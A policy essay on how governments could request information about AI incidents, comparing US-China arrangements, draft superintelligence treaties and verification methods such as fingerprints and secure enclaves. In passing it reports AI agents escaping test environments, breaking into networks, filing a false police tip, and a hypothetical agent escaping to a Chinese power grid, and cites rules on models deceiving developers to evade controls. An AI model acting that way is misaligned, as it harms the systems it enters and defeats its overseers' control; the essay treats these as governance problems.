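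The missing definition of an incident matters more for warnings than it would for requests. A state requesting information can describe what it found in its network, but a state issuing a warning must first decide that something qualifies as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, wonders whether an incident means a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Foreign Minister Wang Yi has emphasised the misuse and abuse of AI (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026), which suggests human culprits, whereas Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable agents as well. Each side could follow its own definition in good faith and still fail to report what the other most wanted to know. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear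 what a notification would contain.

It is also unclear which officials would respond to a message sent through the channel. Bessent and He, who negotiated the arrangement, are economic officials, and neither has an obvious role in handling a network intrusion. The two militaries are working on a separate memorandum about crisis communication, so an AI agent that got into a military network might fall under either arrangement or both.

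The two governments have promised more than this before. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that each side should respond promptly to the other's requests for information about malicious cyber activity, and that a ministerial dialogue would review how well this worked. The dialogue lapsed during Trump's first term. An older agreement on criminal cases lets either justice ministry ask the other for evidence, but it is designed for prosecutions and is far too slow for dealing with an AI agent that is still running. A right to request information would therefore not be new between the two countries, but the earlier versions do not inspire much confidence.

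### What Washington could find out

Lee and Hedlin think the more urgent problem is that neither government gets the information the channel would need from its own AI companies. In the United States, they write, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act have stalled in Congress. The Super Intelligence Force is designing ways for companies to report breaches and hacks, but another body would have to require companies to use them.

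U.S. state reporting laws fill part of the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

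California's definition is narrow, however. It covers:

- a theft of weights or a loss of control over a model, but only if it injures or kills someone;
- harm from a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

An agent that entered a Chinese company's network, copied some files and left might meet none of these tests. If it did meet one, the report would go to the California state government, which may pass it to the federal government but does not have to. Before passing it on, the state must consider the risks to trade secrets and national security. Fifteen days is also a long time for the Chinese government to go without knowing who entered the network.

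The federal government has one power that Lee and Hedlin leave out. Breaking into a computer may be a crime, so federal investigators can look into an intrusion and prosecutors can subpoena a developer's logs. The government could therefore probably get the facts about an incident it already knew of, but it has no dependable way of learning about one, so Lee and Hedlin's basic claim still holds for the United States.

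### What Beijing could find out

China's rules cover more of the development process. In an interview with The Indian Express, the technology analyst Poe Zhao says that companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China may have to file with the authorities and pass a security assessment before launch. Regulators can inspect their training data and algorithms.

But these duties apply only to those who offer a public service. They do not cover a laboratory testing an unreleased agent, and Zhao doubts that publishing a model's weights clearly counts as offering one. A national framework mentions models that deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, but it is only guidance. Lee and Hedlin write that the internet regulator has recently demanded safety tests and safeguards against loss of control. If they mean this framework, they overstate how binding it is.

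The written rules may matter less in China. Lee and Hedlin report that Beijing has sent officials from the internet regulator and the planning commission to AI laboratories to discuss holding back the release of the strongest models. A government that can do this can probably obtain logs when it wants them. It has more trouble finding out that an incident has happened and getting the logs to someone who can interpret them, because its experts and its legal powers are in different institutions.

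The two governments have nearly opposite weaknesses, so Lee and Hedlin propose different remedies. They recommend that the United States make testing mandatory and require outside auditors to report, with an industry body or a government agency choosing and paying the auditors. They recommend that China let its internet regulator set the reporting rules while technical bodies develop and check the tests.

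Neither remedy would solve the problem of open weights, which affects China more because many of its leading developers release their models' weights. If a criminal in a third country downloaded a Chinese model and used it to attack an American hospital, the developer would have no logs of the attack to give Beijing, so China could honestly answer that it did not know.

### Does trust have to come first?

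Kelly and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, argue that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking to each other before the first AI crisis. George Chen, a partner at the advisory firm The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that substance "will come only after mutual trust is built". On this view, it is too early to require either government to answer information requests.

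The record of earlier hotlines suggests that a clause requiring a government to answer calls in a crisis is unlikely to make it do so. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In 2023, China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, takes nearly the opposite position. He told Lim and Kok that the alert system does not require strategic trust because it rests on shared vulnerabilities. He would start with named contacts, agreed types of incident and emergency procedures, which would help establish facts and intentions early in a crisis.

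Sun's approach seems better, partly because questions can build the habit that the others want. As in the nuclear reviews, the American and Chinese contacts could start when nothing is wrong, with questions whose answers are public, such as which rules a regulator has issued this quarter. Each side would learn who replies, how quickly, and how good the answers are. This would not guarantee an answer in a crisis because these officials, unlike most nuclear regulators, are rivals.

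### Espionage and containment

Many American officials would see a Chinese question about an agent's safeguards as reconnaissance. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their outputs, which is known as distillation. The agencies thought the Chinese government likely knew about this. China called the accusation groundless.

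Beijing worries more about containment. In the September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the strongest models and for blocking chip sales to China. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That is a fair description of Bessent's position. Just after the Shenzhen meeting, according to AsiaOne, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In the same week, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres. An honest Chinese answer about what a model can do might help Washington choose its next export controls.

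These fears are reasonable for questions about a model's abilities or how a developer tests them, but much less convincing for questions about a particular break-in. Distillation requires a huge number of model outputs, which nobody could collect through a government hotline. The details of a failed safeguard could help an attacker, but Beijing would not need them to learn whether the developer had stopped the agent.

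A request also discloses information about the state making it. To ask about an intrusion, China would have to reveal that it had noticed one, and roughly where and when. American intelligence would learn something about how well China monitors its networks. If a request had to identify a specific incident, a state using requests to gather intelligence would have to disclose some of its own secrets.

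Beijing's concern about export controls is harder to deal with. The agreement could limit the use of answers, as tax treaties do, but China could not know whether an American official had read an answer before drafting a chip rule.

### An American agent in a Chinese network

Suppose an American developer is testing an agent on hacking tasks. Early on Monday the agent escapes from its test environment, gets into the network of a power company in Guangdong and copies maintenance files. The company notices on Tuesday evening. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious breach, so the authorities know that night. The traces lead to rented servers in the United States. Either an escaped agent or an American intelligence agency preparing to sabotage the grid could have left them.

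| What Washington does | What Beijing learns | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Warns on Monday, before the company notices | The intruder is an American agent, and Washington volunteered this | Whether the warning is complete |
| Warns on Wednesday | The intruder is an American agent | Whether Washington would have spoken up if it had not expected China to find out |
| Answers a Chinese request on Thursday | Whether the developer has stopped the agent, what it copied and where else it went | Whether the answers are true, though China can check some against its own logs |
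| Stays silent, with no duty to answer | Almost nothing | Whether Washington even knows |
| Stays silent after a deadline for answering | Washington cannot or will not explain | Which of the two it is |

Warnings alone are arguably enough. The main danger is that Beijing mistakes an accident for an attack, and a warning would make that much less likely, because a saboteur has little reason to announce an attack. Warning Beijing would also be quicker than waiting for it to ask, and neither side would have to accuse the other.

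But Washington can only warn about incidents it knows of. The developer has to notice that the agent is missing and tell the government, which then has to decide that the incident is serious enough for a warning. Anthropic took about two months to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police. In the Guangdong case, the Chinese power company could easily find the agent before its developer did. A warning channel would then be useless until someone in the United States found out, but Washington could learn of the problem from a Chinese request for information.

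Beijing could also ask questions whose answers it can check against its own logs, such as when the agent entered and which accounts it used, without revealing what the logs contain. A correct reply would prove that Washington had access to real records, but not that the break-in was an accident, since an intelligence agency also keeps records of its operations. Better evidence would be confirmation from the owners of several unrelated systems, some of them American, that the same agent had broken into those systems that night.

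Silence is the hardest response to interpret, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Beijing initially puts the chance that the intrusion was deliberate at 10%, and expects Washington to stay silent after 95% of deliberate operations. If Washington has no duty to answer and developers have no reliable way to report accidents, Beijing also expects silence after 80% of accidents, because Washington often would not know about them. Silence then raises Beijing's estimate only from 10% to about 12%.

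Now suppose that there is a duty to answer and that Beijing believes Washington can get the facts from developers. Beijing then expects silence after only 20% of accidents. If Washington is still silent, Beijing's estimate of the probability that the incident was not an accident rises to about 35%.

A duty to answer Beijing's requests is useful if Washington can get the facts, because an honest government would answer and Beijing could learn something from a refusal. But if Washington accepted the duty before it had the power to collect the information, it would still leave some accidents unexplained, and Beijing would be more likely than it is today to treat them as attacks. Washington could reasonably promise a short first reply within the Vienna Document's 48 hours, but only once American law requires developers to tell it what happened.

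## Request clauses in AI treaties, signed and proposed

The first binding international treaty on AI, which is not yet in force, would let states exchange information about developers but would not require them to answer a specific question. Two draft treaties written by people who want to stop superintelligence development would require states to answer within five days. A third proposal relies on regular audits, which would make many questions unnecessary.

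### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories as of October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. By then, only the EU had ratified it, and China and Australia had not signed.

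According to the Council of Europe, the convention takes effect at least three months after five signatories, including at least three of its member states, have ratified it. If four more signatories ratified it in December 2026, it would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

Article 24 requires each party to report to a Conference of the Parties on how it applies the convention to public bodies and private companies. The first report is due within two years of joining, and further reports are due periodically after that. Under Article 25, the parties exchange relevant information "as appropriate" about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

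Suppose Japan and the United States had both ratified the convention, and an American developer's agent copied patient records from a Japanese hospital. Japan could raise this under Article 25, since the copying affects the patients' right to privacy. But the words "as appropriate" let the United States decide what to share, and Article 25 sets no deadline. Japan could also read the American report under Article 24, but that report need not mention the developer or the hospital. If Japan were still dissatisfied, it could negotiate or take the matter to the Conference, but the convention does not provide for a court to hear the dispute.

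The United States' obligations to Japan would also depend on how it chooses to address private companies under Article 3. Each party can either apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures", and each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act. The treaty database shows no US declaration yet. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova traces the treaty's handling of public authorities and companies to its negotiation within the Council of Europe.

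Article 25 has one advantage over the AI Act. The convention mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use, but the exclusion is "without prejudice to" the exchange of information. A party could therefore ask about a laboratory test like the one from which OpenAI's agent escaped, without first winning the argument that lawyers are having about the AI Act. The requested state could still cite national security, since the convention does not require a party to apply it to activities that protect its security interests. The convention does not cover national defence.

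Some politicians want a stricter treaty. The European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution calling for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The two drafts with a five-day deadline also borrow heavily from arms control.

### A right to clarification in a treaty against superintelligence

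In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It contains a full draft treaty to halt work towards AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require supervision of those above 10²². The United States and China would govern it through an Executive Council, which other states could later join. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and keep the records. The researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

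Under Article XI, any party may raise a concern about how another party is carrying out the agreement, even if the situation is only ambiguous. It sends the concern to the other party, with copies to the Executive Council and the head of the technical body. The other party must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and clarify the situation within five days.

The article is headed "Dispute Resolution", but the requesting state does not have to allege a breach, so the first step works as a right to request information. A request is less private than a bilateral one under the Chemical Weapons Convention because the United States and China see every question. The duty to answer is also weaker, since the requested state has to provide "clarification" but the draft does not require this to be sufficient or to explain how it resolves the doubt. Russia could have argued that its 235 pages about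 Navalny met that standard.

The right to request information covers less than a state worried about AI incidents would want. Australia could ask whether OpenAI had used more than the permitted 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. It probably could not ask why OpenAI's agents got into a government portal, because the agreement limits training, chips and research and contains little about safeguards for models already in use. Requests about enforcement fit the clause more easily. Article IX requires each party to have an agency that penalises restricted research, so Australia could ask whom the American agency had penalised and for what.

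### If the answer does not settle the concern

An unresolved concern would go through up to four further steps:

1. The requesting state asks the Executive Council for help. The Council shares relevant information that it already has, and may tell the technical body to collect documents or hold closed technical sessions.
2. The requesting state can also ask for a challenge inspection, which requires credible information about dangerous AI activities and the agreement of every Council member.
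3. The host state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors, and a state can receive at most 20 such inspections a year.
4. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage by hacking to military strikes on data centres.

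The second step is the weakest. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, MIRI's draft does not exclude the states concerned from the vote, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of a data centre in its own country. Finding a violation in step 4 would apparently need consensus too. The Council also has no deadline for deciding on an inspection, so a state that gets its answer within five days could then wait indefinitely.

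The veto has a practical justification, since neither government is likely to join a treaty that lets others order inspections of its most sensitive sites. The researchers expect both to rely heavily on their own intelligence services anyway, and a refusal to allow an inspection would be informative. Australia, however, has much weaker intelligence services and no seat on the Council. Article XII would let it take Protective Actions without the Council's approval as a last resort, if it had credible evidence. But Australia would not sabotage an American data centre, so in practice it would have to accept the US government's answer or complain publicly.

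Article XII is a more serious matter between the United States and China. If one of them thought the other was close to building superintelligence, an evasive letter, or one with a careless mistake, could become part of the case for an attack. Officials who know this will check every sentence, and the five-day deadline does not leave them enough time to do so.

A state that suspects another of hiding a data centre would do better to request an inspection immediately, as Article X of the draft allows, than to ask a question first. If it waited the full five days for an answer, the other state would have at least six days' warning before inspectors arrived. A detailed question might also reveal that an employee had talked. The draft promises whistleblowers asylum, but that would do little to protect an employee who was still in the country.

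### Why five days?

MIRI's researchers set a five-day limit, half the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten days, because digital developments can spread quickly, and they think even five days may be too long. They also hope a fast procedure will persuade governments to wait for the Council's ruling before taking Protective Actions.

The draft's figures allow a rough test of the first reason. Sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations. If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, a hidden cluster of about 2,300 H100s could finish a run at the banned level of 10²⁴ operations during a five-day wait for an answer, and about 1,200 could do it in ten days. The researchers think that finding a data centre with 10,000 chips is relatively easy, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. The shorter deadline therefore helps a little, because anyone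 trying to finish before the answer was due would need a larger cluster, which is easier to find.

This advantage is limited, since a developer that intends to cheat can start long before anyone asks. One run at the threshold would not be a catastrophe, because the researchers set the threshold slightly below the computing power used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. However, better methods would make a later model trained with the same computing power more capable.

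The second reason is more persuasive. A government that thinks it is in danger will not wait long for a reply, and a prompt one gives its more cautious officials something to cite when they argue for restraint. But this only supports a prompt first reply, which a state can send before it has finished investigating.

### Could Washington get a reliable answer in time?

Suppose the agreement is in force and Australia asks the United States whether an American developer has exceeded the limit on further training for an existing model. If the question reaches Washington at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the United States must acknowledge it by 9 p.m. on Tuesday and provide clarification by 9 a.m. on Saturday. If officials need Monday to get the question to the right agency and Friday to check and approve the reply, the developer has three days to answer.

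That should be enough if the rest of the agreement is working. The developer would keep its large chip clusters in declared facilities, where inspectors would continuously monitor how it used them. The government would update its register of clusters every 90 days. American officials and the technical body could compare the developer's answer with these records.

A question about undeclared work is much harder to answer. If Australia asks whether anyone in the United States is secretly training a banned model, no single company has the answer. When the agreement begins, the draft gives each government 120 days just to find and consolidate its chip clusters. Even after that, an honest government could say only that it had looked and found nothing.

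Incidents fall in between. A company can usually say within days what it already knows about an incident, but it may take weeks to learn whether there were others. Anthropic, for example, found its models' break-ins only by reviewing old test runs.

Request clauses depend on governments being able to make developers cooperate. The US guidance of October 2026 on control incidents is voluntary, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). If the US government accepted a five-day deadline today, it would often depend on a company's goodwill to meet it. A request clause needs regular, non-public information sharing between developers and officials to be in place first, and MIRI's researchers list such sharing among the measures that governments could start now.

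The other draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Its Article XI has the same limits of 36 hours and five days. But its rules for training runs that developers declare in advance suggest that a careful check takes longer. The treaty's agency gets 30 days to review such a run and can extend that period repeatedly, even though it has all the training code. A review before training is less urgent than a suspicion of cheating, but it is odd to expect a government to resolve the suspicion in five days with less information.

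A single deadline for every question is therefore a mistake. It would be better to set the deadline according to where the answer is:

| Question | Where the answer is | Suggested deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer recognise this agent, and has it shut it down? | With the developer's engineers on duty | 48 hours |
| Did the developer declare this training run, and how large was it? | In records that the government or the treaty body already has | 5 days |
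| Which safeguard failed, and what did the agent do? | In logs that somebody has to interpret | 10 days, with corrections afterwards |
| Is anyone in the country secretly training a banned model? | Possibly in no record at all | 5 days for what the government has checked, then an inspection if doubts remain |

A state with something to hide could call every question complicated. The treaty could prevent this by fixing the categories in advance and requiring a partial answer to every question after five days, with a list of what the state still has to check. A state that missed the later date would then have to explain why a particular item was late.

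### Who sees the training records

MIRI's draft and the book's draft have nearly identical request clauses, but they differ in who receives information without having to ask for it.

| | MIRI's draft | The book's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | The United States and China at first | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Vote needed for a challenge inspection | Consensus | Majority |
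| Approval of a supervised training run | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site | Approval by the agency, which is automatic after 30 days of silence |
| Information about declared training runs | The technical body shares it with Washington and Beijing | The agency keeps it confidential unless it finds a violation |

In MIRI's draft, the technical body passes everything it receives or generates to the United States and China, without filtering or withholding any of it. The two governments would therefore rarely need to ask each other about a declared run. Australia and Japan would not automatically get this information, so they would need the request clause most. They would be questioning governments that know far more than they do. The Council must give a requesting state "appropriate" information about its concern, but the United States and China, as the Council's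 two founding members, would decide what is appropriate.

American and Chinese developers would have more to fear from this arrangement than from being asked questions. Before a supervised run, they would have to report all their training code and data. The technical body could also ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training and include its weights. If a checkpoint counts as information, it would go to both governments under Article X. But under Article XIII, no party would get access to a model it did not train unless the owner agreed. The draft does not specify which article prevails, and developers would want that settled before handing anything over.

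The damage might be smaller than it first appears. The code would contain few new ideas, because supervised runs would be below the banned level and could use only techniques on an approved list. The training data could still be valuable to a rival. The researchers accept that verification could leak sensitive information but consider the risk worth taking.

The agency in the book's draft would keep the details of a declared run to itself. If it found a violation, it would give every party enough information to judge whether one had occurred. This protects developers that follow the rules and treats Australia the same as China. It would also make Article XI more important to the largest powers, because they would not receive records automatically. But if a run broke the treaty by using a powerful new method, every government that received evidence of the violation might learn the method.

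The book's arrangement seems better for a treaty with many members, and its majority vote prevents any one state from blocking an inspection. But it works only if the United States and China believe an agency they do not control, on the subject where they trust each other least. The drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law and offer the text only as an illustration. A compromise could keep the records with the agency but let American and Chinese inspectors confirm specific facts on site, such as the size of a run, without taking copies home.

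### Audits in place of questions

Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a "conditional" AI safety treaty that would depend less on states noticing a problem and asking about it. Developers could use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developer's information security and risk management. A network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

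Such audits would make many of Australia's questions to Washington unnecessary. If the American institute had already checked how OpenAI protects its weights and shared its conclusion with the network, Australia could read it without having to show a reason for suspicion, and OpenAI would not have to prepare a separate reply for each government. An auditor with access to the company's systems can also find problems that the company does not know about, which written questions rarely reveal.

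Audits would be less useful for the two kinds of information that change between visits. An auditor who approved a safeguard in March could not explain why it failed in July. An audit of OpenAI also would not reveal whether an American regulator had investigated the failure or fined the company. Australia would still need a right to ask about the failure and the regulator's response.

The audits also have to be good. If each institute examined only its own country's developers, a weak institute could approve a weak company for years, much as Japan's reports on nuclear safety reassured other governments before Fukushima. Foreign institutes could take part, but developers would then have the same worries about secrecy as under MIRI's draft. The American testing body's small budget is another constraint. Other governments would need to be able to ask which version an institute had tested, how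 much access it had and what it had left out.

MIRI's researchers also describe a gradual route to their treaty that begins with routine disclosure. In the second stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering each system's purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centre locations, but not its weights or algorithms. Each government would also warn the other before major training runs. The right to clarification would come only in the fourth stage, with the full treaty.

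It would make more sense to introduce the right to request information together with the first annual reports. The early reports will probably be the least complete, and each government will want to know whether a gap is accidental or deliberate. British officials cleared up some gaps in chemical declarations by asking about them quietly. A clause that allowed questions only about the contents of the reports would let Washington and Beijing do the same, long before either was ready to accept inspectors.

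## How to answer a request without revealing the model

Most questions about safety can be answered without helping anyone copy the model. This gets harder when the requesting state doubts the answer and wants to verify it, because each further check brings an outsider closer to the model's details. A developer may also object that trade law already stops governments from demanding its software secrets.

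### Do trade agreements forbid the question?

Source code is the text that programmers write and a computer turns into a running program. Many recent trade agreements forbid governments from demanding it from foreign companies. *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024) traces these clauses to complaints about governments that made companies disclose their technology as a condition of doing business.

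The USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, has such a clause in its *Digital Trade* chapter (2023). The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement whose members include Japan, Australia and the United Kingdom, also has one, which Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* reproduces. The post-Brexit agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom has one in the part also called *Digital Trade*.

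| Clause | What a government may not demand | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software | A regulator or court may demand it for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against leaks |
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software, on the same condition | Software for critical infrastructure; patent cases; a government may require changes to the code, but the clause does not let a regulator read it |
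| EU-UK agreement, Article 207 | Source code, whether or not as a condition of sale | Courts, competition authorities, and regulators protecting the public safety of users online |

These clauses would rarely block an information request between governments, mainly because they protect only other member countries' companies. If Australia asks the United States about OpenAI, the US government collects the answer from an American company, and the clauses don't limit what it may demand from its own companies. Most safety questions also don't require source code. A digital trade agreement between the United Kingdom and Ukraine, which Jones and colleagues quote, specifies that its clause does not cover an algorithm described in prose.

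Article 19.16 would matter if Canada demanded OpenAI's code directly, as a condition for selling ChatGPT there. Even then, Canada could use the exception for regulators if it had opened a specific investigation. OpenAI could not normally invoke the article, so the US government would have to complain on its behalf.

The same agreements encourage governments to share information. USMCA members must "endeavor" to exchange information on enforcement and compliance in digital trade. The EU and the United Kingdom "shall exchange information on regulatory matters", including emerging technologies. Neither provision requires a government to answer a particular question, but both suggest that the negotiators saw no conflict between protecting code and discussing enforcement.

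The clauses are a bigger obstacle to routine checks before anything has gone wrong. According to Jones and colleagues, critics of the USMCA exception object that it allows access only case by case. The CPTPP is stricter, and a regulator that wanted to read code would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions. Meltzer (2023) is less concerned, arguing in *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models* that exceptions leave governments room to pursue goals such as consumer protection. He seems right about questions that follow an incident, but the critics have the better argument about routine inspections. A regulator could still try to describe a scheduled check of one named model as a "specific" inspection.

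The clauses have already influenced AI law. *Digital Trade Rulez*, in the trade newsletter Most Favoured Nation, quotes Euractiv's account of an internal European Commission note from April 2021. Trade officials asked colleagues drafting the AI Act to remove references to "full" access to source code so that the draft would comply with the EU-UK agreement. The Commission made all the requested changes. Nobody had brought a complaint, so a government may give up a power because of a clause that no tribunal has applied to it.

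### Are weights source code?

On an ordinary reading, model weights are probably neither source code nor an algorithm under Article 19.16 of the USMCA. Programmers write source code, whereas training produces weights, which developers usually store in separate files. The USMCA defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". Weights are a list of numbers, not a sequence of steps, even though the weights and the architecture together determine every step the model takes. Article 19.16 also covers an algorithm only if the source code expresses it.

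But the agreements do not define source code, and Jones and colleagues report that computer scientists have no settled definition either. Some use "code" for machine-learning models too, so a tribunal might extend the clauses to models and perhaps to training data.

The technology industry does not seem sure that the USMCA protects model weights. In November 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) asked the US government to negotiate a separate promise that no member would require disclosure of weights as a condition for marketing an AI application. The CCIA would have little need for this promise if Article 19.16 clearly covered weights, although lobbyists sometimes ask for protection they already have.

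The text of the USMCA may change. On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend the agreement in its current form, according to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026). The agreement remains in force, with annual reviews, and expires in 2036 unless all three governments agree to extend it. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* lists a side letter on source code and model weights among the possible changes.

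An AI treaty could avoid the argument with two sentences. One would provide that no source-code clause prevents a government from collecting information about safety measures. The other would bar any state from demanding weights or source code in a request, which might make developers more willing to accept the first.

### Five ways to answer

A *signed statement* reveals the least. An official or company executive answers in a sentence or two and accepts a legal penalty if the answer is false. The statement should give the model version, the date and who ran the test.

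A *redacted report* is the developer's own test or incident report with the model details blacked out. The surrounding text helps a reader spot contradictions, but whoever redacts the report can also hide embarrassing details. A range, such as "between 10 and 20 failures", would usually protect a secret as well as the vague words in the Sellafield reports, and would be more useful.

For a *third party's finding*, an auditor or safety institute that both governments accept reads the full records and reports only its conclusion. This works if the auditor sees enough, but Jones and colleagues note that developers often decide how much access outside evaluators get, and that many can only query a model from outside. The auditor should therefore state what it was not allowed to see.

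With *supervised reading*, the requesting state sends an expert to the developer's premises. The expert reads the records on the developer's computer, without a phone, and leaves any notes behind. Ireland's lawyers were allowed to read the Sellafield reports but could not pass on what they read. To avoid this, the requesting and requested states should agree beforehand on what the expert may report, perhaps a yes or no to each of five questions. An expert who reads about a clever training method cannot be made to forget it, so the developer would worry less about a safety specialist or a lawyer than about an engineer who builds models.

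A *test run on the model* requires the least trust in what anyone says, but it normally reveals the most. The tester sees the model's answers, which may be dangerous if the test is for dangerous abilities. The developer may see the questions and train its next model to pass. Both problems become much smaller if neither side can look inside the computer that runs the test, so a well-protected test can reveal less than a redacted report.

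### A fingerprint that fixes which model is meant

A state that asks about a model needs to know that everyone is discussing the same one. A cryptographic commitment can help confirm this. It is a published fingerprint of a file, and it reveals nothing useful about the file's contents. SHA-256, a standard method more than twenty years old, turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of 64 letters and digits. Changing one weight in the model produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

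A developer would use it like this:

1. When it releases a model, it computes the fingerprint of the weights and publishes it with the date.
2. A state that sends a question quotes the fingerprint.
3. Anyone with authorised access to the weights, such as an auditor, computes the fingerprint again and checks that it matches.

The developer can also fingerprint each layer of the model separately and combine the results into one fingerprint for the whole. It can then prove that a particular layer belongs to the model without showing the others.

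Fingerprints also work for documents. If a developer publishes a test report's fingerprint on the day it finishes the report, it cannot secretly rewrite the report when a question arises a year later. If the answer is short, such as "passed" or "failed", anyone could compute the fingerprint of each possible answer and see which one matches. The developer must therefore add a long random number to the answer before computing the fingerprint, and keep that number secret until it reveals the answer.

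Fingerprinting is the most mature of the technical aids, and governments could use it now. But it is hard to decide what counts as a version, because a developer may update a model every few weeks or compress it to save money, and each change produces a new fingerprint. *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* (Kushe, 2026) argues that India should have secured a definition of the fixed version that an auditor examines. An AI treaty also needs such a definition, and a duty to publish a new fingerprint after every change.

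### A secure enclave: testing inside a sealed computer

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains as background how someone can check an enclave remotely. The chip signs a report on the software it has loaded, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The report includes a fresh number from the person checking, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

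Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used an enclave to test a model without showing the weights to the auditor or the test to the developer:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test.
2. The enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs a report on both.
3. The developer and the auditor check this report. The developer then encrypts the model for the enclave and uploads it, and the auditor does the same with the test.
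4. The enclave decrypts both, takes their fingerprints and runs the test.
5. It releases one overall result, with a signed certificate that ties the result to the two fingerprints. The certificate goes into a public log.

The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, and 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The enclave ran on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave. Every 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents.

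That is too slow for a chatbot but fast enough for a treaty test. A test with 400 answers of 500 tokens each would take about 30 hours and cost less than $12. The model's size is a greater obstacle than speed. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, and the compressed version answered 51.4% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the fuller version on the graphics chip. A government that tested a compressed copy might therefore get a different result than it would from the model on sale. Graphics chips with enclave features would remove much of the delay, but the largest models need many chips, and when Schnabl and colleagues wrote, the protection did not extend across several.

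Everyone involved also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The systems that Schnabl and colleagues discuss come mainly from American companies, including Intel, AMD, Amazon and Nvidia. A Chinese official would have to believe that none of these companies would sign a false report if Washington asked, or help Washington extract a Chinese model. Repeating the test on hardware from several manufacturers makes a false result less likely, but it also makes theft easier, because a thief has more machines to attack and needs to break only one enclave to get the weights.

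Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-funded state, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. For now, enclaves suit friendly governments and models of moderate size. The United States and China would do better to keep the machine that runs the enclave in a room both can guard, and not to put their most valuable models on that machine.

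### A zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince someone that a calculation is correct without showing the secret numbers it uses. The protection comes from mathematics, so neither side has to trust a chip manufacturer.

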